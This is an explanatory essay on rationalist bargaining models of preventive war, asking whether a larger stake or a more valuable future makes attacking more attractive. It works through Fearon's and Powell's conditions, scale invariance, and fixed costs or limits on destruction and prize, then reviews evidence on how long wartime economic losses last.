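# Does a more valuable future change the case for preventive war?

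## What is a preventive war, and how is the choice to start one modelled?

A preventive war is a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later relative to a rival. The state that starts it is called the declining state and its rival the rising state, though the declining state may well be the stronger of the two when it attacks. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which much of the current work on the subject builds on, cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. In 1914, for instance, German leaders watched the Russian army grow and worried about what a stronger Russia would do.

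President Dwight Eisenhower considered preventive war in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in which Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of deterring the Soviets continued indefinitely, the United States might have to ask whether "our duty to future generations" required it to start the war at the best moment it could choose. If a leader who reasons this way comes to believe that the future is worth ten times as much as he had thought, his case for attacking might grow stronger, grow weaker or stay the same. Working out which requires a model of the choice.

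A state starts a preventive war to stop a long-term shift in the balance of power, and a pre-emptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) draw this distinction in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Pre-emption makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than shoot it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

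A declining state may want to fight a preventive war even if it is sure that its rival will never attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled a great deal of oil. On Fearon's reading, the war aimed to stop Iraq from getting that kind of leverage.

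### War as a failed bargain

In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe a change in how political scientists explain war. They used to explain a war by showing that the attacker stood to gain more than it would lose. The newer approach starts from the fact that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Since both would be better off reaching the same result without that destruction, political scientists now try to explain why they fail to do so.

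Fearon illustrates this with two people who can split $100 in any way they agree on. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The range of possible deals is $40 wide because the fight would cost them $40 in total.

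The same is true when one side is much stronger. If it would win nine times in ten, fighting is worth $70 to it and less than nothing to the other side, so both do better if the stronger side takes $75 and the other takes $25. A difference in strength affects how much each side gets, but doesn't by itself give either a reason to go to war.

Fearon lists three assumptions that the argument needs: there is one true probability that a given side would win, leaders do not enjoy gambling on defeat, and the two sides can divide the stake finely enough. Powell thinks the last two matter less than they seem to. Even if the prize is a throne that only one prince can sit on, the rivals could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the destruction. But they have no way to make the loser of the draw respect the result.

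Fearon gives two main reasons why states fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot safely reveal. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. When the two sides' estimates add up to well over 100%, as these do, there may be no settlement that satisfies both. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

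The other answer, and the one that explains preventive war, is the commitment problem. The rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Even if it is sincere today, it will have a strong incentive to reopen the terms once it is stronger, and no court stands above states to hold it to a treaty. Fearon applies this to 1914. Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep such a promise. He notes that the Germans seem to have hoped early in the crisis that Russia would back down, so the fear of Russian growth probably made them readier to risk a war without being enough to cause one.

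Powell gives a further argument for commitment problems as a cause of war. Over the course of 1939, Britain grew more confident that it understood what Hitler wanted, and it fought because it was unwilling to give it to him. This fits poorly with the idea that ignorance alone causes war, which implies that war should become less likely as the two sides learn about each other.

### Fearon's condition

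Fearon put the commitment problem into a small model. Time is divided into periods, such as years. In each period, a rising state and a declining state dispute a stake worth 1, which represents all the territory, trade or influence at issue. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. War can happen only once. The winner keeps the whole stake in every period from then on, and the loser gets nothing.

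The rising state wins a war today with probability r1, and a war from the next period onwards with probability r2, where r2 is larger than r1. The declining state wins a war today with probability p = 1 − r1. War also costs the declining state a one-off amount c, in the same units as the stake.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker puts on the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.7, a stake of 1 counts as 0.7 today if it comes next period and as 0.49 if it comes the period after. A stake of 1 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or about 3.33. A low δ can mean that the decision-maker is impatient or that there may not be a next period. Tingley uses the second interpretation in *The Dark Side of the Future*, in a laboratory test of Fearon's model.

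Now compare the declining state's two options. If it fights today, it wins the entire stream with probability 1 − r1 and pays c:

War now = (1 − r1)/(1 − δ) − c

The value of peace takes a little more work, and the easiest way is to start from the next period and come back. By then the rising state is at full strength. It has no reason to offer more than the bare minimum that keeps the declining state from fighting, so from that point on the declining state's future is worth exactly what a war would be worth to it then, (1 − r2)/(1 − δ) − c. Any generosity has to come today, and the most that the rising state can hand over today is the whole stake, worth 1. (It can't borrow to offer more. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a lender would run into the same commitment problem, as nobody could force the rising state to repay.) So:

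Best possible peace = 1 + δ × [(1 − r2)/(1 − δ) − c]

The declining state attacks if war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

1 − r1 − c(1 − δ) > 1 − δ·r2 − δ·c(1 − δ)

and cancelling the 1s and moving the cost terms to the right leaves Fearon's condition for preventive war:

δ·r2 − r1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is the shift in power, with tomorrow's odds discounted by δ. The right side is the cost of war, which shrinks fast as δ rises because (1 − δ) appears twice. One factor spreads the one-off cost over the whole stream. The other appears because peace only delays the declining state's loss of c. Next period the rising state will demand concessions until the declining state is no better off than if it had fought then and borne c.

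In Tingley's experiment, the rising state's chance of winning a war increases from r1 = 0.3 to r2 = 0.7, and war costs c = 0.2. His two treatments differ only in δ.

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stake, in every period | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| War now | 2.13 | 0.80 |
| War next period | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Best possible peace | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| δ·r2 − r1 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| c(1 − δ)² | 0.018 | 0.098 |
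| Declining state's choice | war | peace |

In the left-hand column, the rising state can't prevent war even by giving up everything it has today. For the cost of war alone to keep the peace, c would have to exceed about 2.1, more than two full periods' worth of the stake. Alternatively, with c left at 0.2, the rising state's future chance of winning would have to stay below about 45%.

In the right-hand column, the rising state needs to offer the declining state a share of only 0.73 today, rather than everything. Next period it cuts that share to 0.16, which the declining state accepts because it puts little weight on the future.

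Baliga and Sjöström prove a version of this result that holds however the two sides negotiate, not only when the rising state makes all the offers. Its condition is harder to satisfy because it allows for the possibility that the declining state does better in the later bargaining. War is unavoidable if (δ·r2 − r1)/(1 − δ) is larger than the declining state's cost plus δ times the rising state's cost. With Tingley's numbers, where each side's cost is 0.2, and δ = 0.7, the first quantity is 0.63 and the second is 0.34, so war occurs under any bargaining procedure.

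In theory, either state might be able to avert a preventive war. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, under which a power that had gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The declining state would have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, because its bargaining position would never drop. But that promise, too, is hard to believe.

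Powell shows that the same mechanism applies to preventive war, first-strike advantages and quarrels over land that is itself a source of military strength. He defines the bargaining surplus as what remains of the total after setting aside what each side could secure by force. In all three cases, a deal becomes impossible if one side's power grows by more than that surplus in a single period. The speed of the shift therefore matters. A rival that gains the same strength in many small steps may never trigger a war, since no single step is larger than the surplus.

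### A stake worth 1

All of these models set the stake to 1. Fearon and Tingley both do this, and Baliga and Sjöström describe their resource as "normalized to size one". This is ordinary practice and does no harm in studying how a shift in power leads to war, but it is a problem if the question is whether the size of the stake matters, because it removes that size from the analysis.

The size of the stake enters the model through c, the cost of war as a fraction of one period's stake. In Tingley's example, c is 0.2. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their c is large even if neither expects much damage. If V is the total value the two sides could divide in each period, and K is a cost of war that does not grow with V, then c = K/V. When V is ten times larger, c falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so Fearon's condition becomes easier to meet. But if the damage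 grows in proportion to V, c stays at 0.2 and the choice does not change.

Powell builds the second possibility into his model. Instead of a one-off bill, war destroys a fraction d of the stake in every period from then on, which he suggests is perhaps the more natural assumption. His reason is that a one-off cost becomes trivial next to the whole stream as δ approaches 1, so that very patient states can fight almost for free. He also lets the declining state make the offers. With his payoffs, the declining state attacks if

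(δ·r2 − r1)(1 − d) > d

This condition does not include c or V. When the discount factor δ is close to 1, a rise in the rival's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 makes preventive war worthwhile if the fighting destroys less than about 29% of the stake, whatever the stake is worth.

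## Why does multiplying all the value at stake leave the choice unchanged?

Powell's condition contains no V because the damage in his model grows with the stake. This is easier to see in a simpler comparison, without discounting or rounds of bargaining.

A declining state can fight now or accept whatever peace brings. If it fights, the war destroys a fraction d of the total value V, so (1 − d)V survives. The victor holds a fraction g of what survives and the loser keeps the other 1 − g. The declining state wins with probability p, so on average it ends up with

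War = [p·g + (1 − p)(1 − g)] × (1 − d)V

If it doesn't fight, it expects a share s of the undamaged total:

Peace = sV

The total value at stake, V, multiplies both the value of fighting and the value of not fighting, so it cancels. The state fights if [p·g + (1 − p)(1 − g)](1 − d) is larger than s.

Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning (p = 0.6), the victor holds 90% of what survives (g = 0.9), and the war destroys 20% of everything (d = 0.2). The state can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 of what survives, and only 80% survives, so war is worth 0.464V. The state fights if it expects 40% of the total in peace, but not if it expects 50%.

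| Total value | War | Peace, expecting 40% | Peace, expecting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.4 | 40 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 46,400 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

Raising V from 100 to 100,000 multiplies both the average gain from fighting and the loss from defeat by 1,000, so the choice stays the same. For the state that expects 40%, the average gain rises from 6.4 to 6,400. When V is 100, defeat leaves it with 8 instead of the 40 it could have had in peace. When V is 100,000, defeat leaves it with 8,000 instead of 40,000.

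If multiplying all the values in a model by some number multiplies the worth of every option by that number, the choice stays the same, just as it would if we counted the same wealth in cents instead of dollars. This property is called scale invariance. It fails if something in the model stays fixed while the rest grows, such as a war that costs $10 billion however rich the world is.

The choice does depend on the four fractions. With the other numbers unchanged, the state expecting 40% fights if war destroys less than 31% of everything, while the state expecting 50% fights only if it destroys less than about 14%. Anyone who thinks a more valuable future strengthens the case for preventive war has to say which of the fractions it changes, and in which direction.

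The peace share s, which comes out of bargaining, also stays the same when all the value at stake is multiplied. A richer rival can offer more in absolute terms, but it has no reason to offer a larger fraction. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. A war at that point would be worth (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.272 of the total to it, so a rising state that concedes no more than it must will offer 27.2% from then on, whether the total is 100 or 100,000.

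Fearon's model, which includes time and bargaining, gives the same result. If the stake is V in every period instead of 1, and war costs the declining state cV instead of c, then war and the best possible peace are both worth V times as much as before, and V cancels from his condition for war. With Tingley's numbers, a stake of 1,000 and δ = 0.7, war is worth 2,133 to the declining state and the best possible peace 1,560, so it fights, as it would with a stake of 1. With δ = 0.3, war is worth 800 and peace 1,069, so it accepts a deal, again as it would with a stake of 1. The rising state can hand over 1,000 today rather than 1, but the declining state would also win 1,000 times as much by fighting.

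### Two countries with separate wealth

So far the two sides have divided a single total. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli 2007) instead gives each country its own wealth, so one can be much richer than the other. War costs each country a fraction C of its own wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. C and G together cannot exceed 1, because a country can't lose more than it has.

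Take a country with wealth w1 that is thinking of attacking a rival with wealth w2. It wins G·w2 with probability p, loses G·w1 with probability 1 − p, and pays C·w1 in any case. It attacks if

p·G·w2 > [C + (1 − p)·G]·w1

Dividing both sides by G and by w1 gives

p × (w2/w1) > C/G + (1 − p)

C and G affect the choice only through their ratio, C/G, which is the cost of war relative to its spoils. A war that destroys 10% of each country's wealth and gives the winner 40% of the loser's is exactly as tempting as one that destroys 5% and gives the winner 20%. The wealth of the two countries also matters only through the ratio between them.

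If each side has an even chance of winning, the condition becomes w2/w1 > 1 + 2C/G. With C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, a country attacks any rival that is more than 1.5 times as rich as it is.

| Attacker's wealth | Rival's wealth | Expected spoils | Expected losses | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 30 | yes |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | yes |
| 100 | 140 | 28 | 30 | no |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 | no |

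The poorer country attacks because it has an even chance of winning despite its smaller wealth, and it has less to lose. Jackson and Morelli treat this as one extreme. At the other extreme, the richer country always wins, so it attacks whenever its rival's wealth is more than C/G of its own, which is a quarter with these numbers.

In the intermediate case, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the combined wealth. A country with 100 facing a rival with 200 has a one-in-three chance of winning. Its expected winnings are 1/3 × 0.4 × 200 = 26.7, and its expected loss of territory or treasure is 2/3 × 0.4 × 100, also 26.7. These two amounts are equal whatever the countries own. Because fighting also has a cost, both countries expect to lose overall, so neither wants a war.

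In all three cases the choice depends on the ratio of the two countries' wealth, so it can change if only one of them grows. Jackson and Morelli use this to explain why empires stop expanding. A country that keeps winning gets richer relative to its remaining neighbours, until even a certain victory costs it more than the neighbour is worth. If all the countries had grown at the same rate, it would be no closer to that point.

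#### Leaders who gain more than they risk

Countries don't make decisions, leaders do, and a leader may not gain and lose in the same proportion as everyone else. Jackson and Morelli measure this with what they call political bias, the leader's share of the spoils of war divided by the leader's share of the wealth at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1. The bias, B, multiplies the spoils:

B·p·G·w2 > [C + (1 − p)·G]·w1

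Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4 as before. The ruler of one owns 10% of his country and would take 20% of any spoils, so his bias is 2. His country's expected gain from war is 20 and its expected loss is 30. The ruler's own expected gain is 4 (20% of 20) and his expected loss is 3 (10% of 30), so he goes to war. At these odds and with equal wealth, any leader with a bias above 1.5 would do the same.

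The ruler makes the same choice if both countries are 1,000 times richer, because he then compares 4,000 with 3,000. The same is true if he owns 1% of the country and would take 2% of the spoils, because he then compares 0.4 with 0.3. The bias affects whether there is a war, but it doesn't make the size of the stake matter.

The argument is weaker, though, in its treatment of leaders' bias. Jackson and Morelli use bias to mean anything that makes a leader's incentives differ from the country's, including glory, personal power, the chance of re-election and the fear of losing office after a defeat. They write all of these as shares of wealth, but it is hard to see why glory should grow in proportion to GDP. Take a ruler who owns 10% of the country and would get 10% of the spoils. He expects to gain 2 from a war and lose 3, so he stays at peace. If he also values the triumph itself at 3 and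 has an even chance of victory, his expected gain rises to 3.5, and he attacks. Now make both countries ten times richer and keep the triumph worth 3 to him. His expected gain is 21.5 and his expected loss is 30, so he stays at peace. A motive whose value doesn't grow with wealth therefore makes leaders of richer countries less warlike, because the material risks of war grow while the motive stays the same size.

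#### Paying to avoid a war

In Jackson and Morelli's model, one country can also pay another not to attack. When a country with 100 threatens a rival with 200 at even odds, it expects to gain 10 from the war and the rival expects to lose 40. Any payment between 10 and 40 leaves both better off than fighting. That range is 30 wide, which equals the cost of the fight, as in Fearon's $100 example, and is 10% of the combined wealth. Two unbiased leaders who can make binding promises therefore always find a deal. Jackson and Morelli suggest this as a reason why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming their leaders tend to be less biased.

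If promises don't bind, the payment must also leave the threatening country with no reason to attack afterwards. In the example, that takes at least 20, which leaves the countries with 120 and 180, a ratio of 1.5. The rival would pay that. But if the rival starts with 1,000, it has to pay 340 to bring the ratio down to 1.5, and it would rather fight because it expects a war to cost it only 280. With these values of C and G, payments can't prevent war once one country is more than four times as rich as the other. Corchón (2009) and a co-author reach a similar result in their own model, where transfers fail to prevent war if the two sides' resources are very unequal or war costs little enough. If both countries become a thousand times richer, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does whether payments can prevent war.

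Payments can also shift the balance of power, and then multiplying all the value at stake can change the choice. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have wealth of 100 each, C and G are both 0.1, and one country has a leader with a bias of 4. A payment of 10 raises that country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, and it attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. Jackson and Morelli chose these odds as an illustration. Their general model doesn't require a country with 108,000 to have the same odds against a rival with 92,000 as a country with 108 has against a rival with 92, so scale invariance needs that as an extra assumption.

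Most models assume that multiplying both sides' military spending by the same number leaves their chances of winning unchanged. *Civil War*, Blattman and Miguel's 2010 survey of research on internal conflict, gives the most common contest function, the formula that turns the two sides' spending into their chances of winning. If the sides spend x1 and x2, the first wins with probability x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m), where m is how much weapons matter to the outcome. With m = 2, a side that spends 30 against 20 wins 69% of the time, and so does a side that spends 3,000 against 2,000. A formula based on the difference in spending would give different chances in the two cases, because the difference is 10 in the first and 1,000 in the second.

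### Poor countries and bad years

Civil wars are a useful test of this argument because the groups that fight them also compare what they could win with what they would lose. They are not preventive wars in the sense used here, since neither side need be in decline. Blattman and Miguel call the link between low income and civil war one of the most robust relationships in the literature. The usual explanation is that the poor have little to lose. A farmer who leaves a poor field to join a rebellion gives up a small harvest.

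But rebels in a poor country also have little to win. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a summary of a project by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel for a research programme at Oxford, describes the older contest models as "income-neutral" for this reason. In those models, each side divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. When income rises, a day spent fighting costs more in lost production but also brings in more loot, so the amount of fighting typically does not fall. According to the same summary, a bigger prize gives more reason to fight in bargaining models such as Fearon's and Powell's. That holds only if the cost of war grows more slowly than the prize.

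Poor countries have more civil wars, and civil wars tend to follow a sudden fall in income. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) conclude that the low cost of fighting can explain why wars follow bad years, but not why poor countries have more of them.

In their model, two groups live side by side and either can attack the other. Each can go on producing, or give up that income for a chance at taking everything. Blattman and Miguel set out the condition for peace, which in the notation used here is

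θ × [1 − 2p(1 − d)] ≥ δ × [p·F1 − F2]

Here θ is current output, p is the attacker's chance of winning and d is the fraction of output that the war destroys. F1 is the value of the future to a group that has won, and F2 is its value to a group that has stayed at peace. The left side is what a group gives up now by attacking, and the right side is what it stands to gain later. The factor of 2 is there because the winner gets both groups' output.

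Suppose each group produces 100 in every period and the discount factor δ is 0.5. Peace is then worth 200 to each group, with 100 now and 100 for the discounted future. An attacker wins with probability 0.55, and war destroys 20% of current output. The winner keeps both groups' output for good, and the loser gets nothing. Winning is worth 160 now and 200 for the discounted future, so attacking is worth 0.55 × 360 = 198. Neither group attacks, because peace is worth more.

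| | Each group's output now | Each group's output later | Peace | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary country | 100 | 100 | 200 | 198 | peace |
| Poor country | 70 | 70 | 140 | 138.6 | peace |
| Ordinary country in a bad year | 70 | 100 | 170 | 171.6 | war |

The poor country and the country having a bad year have the same income today. In the poor country, what a group gives up by fighting and the future it could win are both smaller in the same proportion. In the country having a bad year, a group also gives up less by fighting, but the future it could win is as valuable as ever. With these numbers, peace breaks down when output falls below about 83% of its usual level, whether that level is 10 or 10,000. For any numbers that make the right side of the condition positive, a bad enough year leads to war, because the left side shrinks towards zero as θ does.

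In an earlier version of the argument, *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), each group weighs what it would lose by mobilising against the risk that the other will attack first. When neither group knows exactly how badly the other is doing, fear may lead both to arm in conditions that would otherwise have kept them at peace.

Poor countries have more civil wars, perhaps partly because wars make countries poor. Blattman and Miguel warn that causation runs in this direction too. They also point out that poor countries often have weak institutions that cannot hold the two sides to a deal. Neither explanation depends on how much there is to fight over.

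The amount can matter if the prize and the cost of fighting don't change in proportion. Blattman and Miguel report a result from Fearon's later work in which income has no effect on conflict if the state gets all its revenue from income taxes, because the value of controlling the state then rises at the same rate as the wages a rebel gives up. They contrast this with a model by Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó (2004), in which the effect depends on where the new income comes from. A boom in a capital-intensive industry such as oil makes the state worth more without raising wages, so the risk of conflict rises. A boom in a labour-intensive industry has the opposite effect.

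### What has to scale together

Several conditions have to hold for V to cancel in the running example when total value is multiplied by some number. If two of them fail, the failures could happen to offset each other, but there is no general reason to expect this.

- War destroys the same fraction of everything. A richer world that loses no more cities than a poor one would have a smaller d.
- The victor ends up with the same fraction of what survives, and so does the loser. This fails if there is a limit to how much a victor can seize or use, or if the victor's advantage grows faster than the total.
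- The odds stay the same, both for a war now and for a war later. If wealth buys weapons, both sides' spending can rise as long as the chances depend on the ratio between them.
- Leaders feel the same way about a gamble when the amounts are larger. At V = 100, the declining state that expects 40% in peace chooses a 60% chance of 72 and a 40% chance of 8 over a certain 40. It has to make the same choice between a gamble on 72,000 or 8,000 and a certain 40,000.
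- The present and the future grow by the same factor. A bad year starts a war in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model because it lowers current output and leaves later output alone.

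## What happens if the destruction or the prize has an upper limit?

In the running example, war is worth 0.464V to the declining state. If it expects 40% of the total in peace, war is better by 0.064V, whatever the size of V. This no longer holds if some cost or gain stays the same size while V grows.

### A cost that does not grow

Suppose the war also costs the state a fixed amount K, such as the price of equipping an invasion fleet. With K = 16, war is ahead by 0.064V − 16. When V is 100, the state expects to gain 6.4 and pay 16, so it stays at peace. When V is 1,000, it expects to gain 64 and still pays 16, so it attacks. It switches at V = 16/0.064 = 250. In general,

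Threshold V = K / ([p·g + (1 − p)(1 − g)](1 − d) − s)

Doubling K doubles the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on how much more war is worth than peace before subtracting K. For a state that expects 46% of V in peace, the difference is only 0.004V, so it doesn't attack until V passes 4,000. For a state that expects 50%, war is worth 0.036V less than peace even before subtracting K, so it doesn't attack at any V.

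Fearon's condition for war, δ·r2 − r1 > c(1 − δ)², behaves the same way, because c is the cost of war relative to the stake, and it falls as the stake grows if the cost is fixed. With Tingley's odds and δ = 0.3, the left side is −0.09. The right side can't go below zero, so the declining state takes a deal however large the stake becomes. With δ = 0.45, the left side is 0.015. A cost of 0.2 on a stake of 1 makes the right side about 0.06, so there is peace. If the stake grows to just over four times its size and the cost stays at 0.2, the right side falls below 0.015 and the declining state attacks.

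This doesn't carry over to every kind of war. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a form of brinkmanship in which each side can grab disputed territory and try to commit itself to not backing down. If one side succeeds, the other has to give in or fight, and if both succeed, they fight. A side that succeeds can demand whatever leaves its rival just willing to give in, so a more costly war allows bigger demands and, in this model, makes war more likely. If the two sides start with equal shares and equal odds, and neither minds risk, a successful grab wins extra territory worth exactly what war would cost the rival. If that cost is fixed at 16, the grab wins an extra 16 whether the stake is 100 or 100,000, so a richer stake gives neither side more reason to try it.

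### A limit on destruction

Suppose that war can't destroy more than 20 units, perhaps because the weapons can only reach so many targets, and that a state expects 50% of the total in peace. Up to V = 100 the limit changes nothing, because 20% of the total is no more than 20. Above that, the state can expect 0.58 × (V − 20) from war. At V = 145 this is 72.5, the same as it expects in peace, and at higher values it expects more from war. At V = 1,000 it expects 568.4 from war and 500 from peace, and the destruction is only 2% of the total.

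The limit on destruction can lead a state to attack when it otherwise never would have, whereas a fixed cost could only delay an attack that the fractions already favoured. As V grows, the fraction destroyed shrinks towards zero, so any state that expects a share of less than 58% in peace will attack if V is large enough, while one that expects 60% never will.

The peace share may also rise, but by less than the value of fighting now. If destruction becomes negligible, the rising state's later offer in the earlier example goes from 27.2% of the total to 34%, while the value of fighting now goes from 46.4% to 58%. The second increase is larger because the declining state has better odds now than it will have later.

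In Powell's model, a very patient declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the stake, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If it destroys 2%, the threshold is just over 2 points. If the damage has an upper limit, d falls toward zero as the stake grows more valuable, so even small shifts in power become dangerous.

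Powell discusses an extreme version of this, in which two states are bargaining over land and gaining a particular mountain pass or river would suddenly improve one side's odds of winning a war. If war does a fixed, one-time amount of damage, any such jump in the odds, however small, can lead to war between sufficiently patient states. Such terrain is common, so this result would matter a great deal if it were true. Powell argues that it isn't robust, because it depends on that damage having become almost negligible. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war.

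### A limit on the prize

There may also be a limit to what a victor can take. The dispute may be over one place, as in 1939, when the Soviet Union went to war after Finland refused to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon uses the case to explain why the Finns feared further demands, but it also shows that a prize needn't be a share of the loser's economy. A conqueror might also be able to carry off gold and machinery but get little useful work out of a hostile population.

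Suppose that the declining state holds 40% of the total value, V, and would keep that share in peace. War destroys 20% of everything, so the state loses 0.08V. It has a 60% chance of winning, which would let it seize at most 10 units. Assume that defeat brings no loss beyond the damage. The state then expects to seize 6 units, so war is worthwhile only while V is below 75. At V = 50 it would lose 4 to gain 6, while at V = 1,000 it would lose 80 for the same gain. If the rival could also seize 10 units after a victory, the expected gain would fall to 2 and war would stop being worthwhile at V = 25.

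If the prize has an upper limit but the destruction does not, a more valuable future makes war less likely. Fearon's c, the cost of war relative to the prize, rises with the value of the future, V, because the state has more to lose and no more to gain.

### Why the fixed terms stop mattering

In each of these examples, the advantage of war over peace has the form

War − Peace = A·V + B

where A collects everything that grows in proportion to the total and B collects everything that doesn't. The table gives this advantage at three values of V.

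| | War − Peace | V = 50 | V = 200 | V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 16, state expects 40% in peace | 0.064V − 16 | −12.8 | −3.2 | +48 |
| Destruction of at most 20, state expects 50% in peace | 0.08V − 11.6 (above V = 100) | −1.8 | +4.4 | +68.4 |
| Prize of at most 10, state holds 40% | 6 − 0.08V | +2 | −10 | −74 |

Dividing AV + B by V gives A + B/V. A fixed loss of 16 is 32% of V when V is 50 and 1.6% when V is 1,000. As V grows, B/V goes to zero, and the sign of A determines the choice. If A and B have the same sign, V never affects the choice. If they have opposite signs, the choice changes once, at V = −B/A. If A is zero, the sign of B determines the choice at every V.

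The ruler who valued a military triumph at 3 fits this pattern. For him A is −0.01 and B is 1.5, where V is the wealth of each of the two equal countries, so he stops wanting a war once V exceeds 150.

Destruction can grow with V and still matter less as V rises, if it grows more slowly than V. If destruction is 2√V, for example, it rises from 20 when V is 100 to 200 when V is 10,000. The state that expects half the total in peace then attacks once V passes about 210, compared with 145 when destruction stays at 20.

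A more valuable future therefore strengthens the case for war only if A is positive, meaning that war would be the better choice if we ignored everything that doesn't grow with V. For the state that expects half the total, whether A is positive depends on whether the destruction grows with V.

### Does war destroy the present or the future?

One view is that war mainly destroys what exists today, such as cities, factories and people now alive. If most of V lies in things that nobody has built yet, weapons can't destroy it. Once the survivors have rebuilt, their descendants go on to much the same future, so the loss from the war is the expense of rebuilding plus whatever people went without in the meantime. That loss is the same however valuable the following century turns out to be.

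The opposing view is that war can damage the future. The survivors may be permanently worse off, with less capital, worse institutions and a smaller population, or there may be no survivors. Such a war destroys more when the future would have been more valuable.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year. With a discount factor of 0.98 per year, its whole future is worth 5,000. Now suppose a war cuts its output by 12%.

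| | Loss lasts ten years | Loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 100 a year (future worth 5,000) | 110 (2.2%) | 600 (12%) |
| Output rises to 1,000 a year after ten years (future worth 41,768) | 110 (0.3%) | 5,012 (12%) |

If the country recovers after ten years, the loss is 110 whatever happens later. If it never recovers, the war destroys 12% of the value of every later year, and so 12% of their total value, however large that is. The destruction fraction d therefore stays the same as V grows when the loss is permanent, so a permanent loss belongs in A and a temporary one in B.

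#### How long the losses last

*The Economic Consequences of War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) covers 135 conflicts over the past 75 years and compares the 115 countries involved with countries that stayed at peace. Real GDP fell by 12% on average, and the gap widened from 3.3% at the start of the conflict to 16% ten years later. Investment collapsed and stayed low. In theory, it should rise after a war until the country has caught up, because the remaining machines and buildings are scarcer and earn more. Benmelech and Monteiro's explanation is that war damages the property that firms use as security for loans. Real domestic credit fell by 20%, so firms couldn't borrow enough to rebuild.

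This is good evidence against quick recovery, but weaker evidence about a war between great powers. Civil wars make up 78% of the sample. After ten years, output was down 18% in countries that had fought civil wars and 10% in those that had fought other states. Wars between states left investment largely unaffected, and investment fell only marginally in high-income countries. A loss that lasts ten years may also not be permanent.

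*The Price of War* covers a longer period, from 1870 to 2023, and 60 economies. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) find that a war of average intensity leaves output almost 10% below its earlier trend in the country where the fighting takes place. The capital stock and productivity also fall sharply, and judicial independence and the quality of institutions decline persistently. The damage to institutions is the most likely to hold back the country's later development.

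Countries that fight on someone else's territory have no fall in output. Federle and colleagues think that military spending probably hides the damage, and they point out that output can rise in wartime while people become worse off. A declining state that looked only at output might conclude that fighting abroad would do it little harm.

Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, calls the cost of war a "sufficient statistic" in rationalist models of war, meaning that it is the only measure of the damage such models require. He also notes that most of what economists know about this cost comes from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States. One number is enough if the stake is fixed, but to work out how a more valuable future changes the choice, we need separate numbers for the losses that grow with V and the losses that don't. An average fall in output after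 a war combines the two.

In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013) try to separate temporary from permanent losses, using data on consumption in 24 countries over more than a century. According to their 2010 working paper, consumption falls by about 30% over six years in the average disaster, and roughly half of that fall is later reversed. This suggests a permanent loss of around 15%, though not all of their disasters are wars.

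*Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth* (2025) compares the regions of the former Yugoslavia with estimates of how they would have developed without the wars of the 1990s. In 89% of the regions, the loss of income per head looks permanent. Only nine regions returned to their earlier path, probably helped by stronger institutions and closer ties with Western Europe. Some of the damage may be due to the break-up of the country, which happened at the same time as the fighting.

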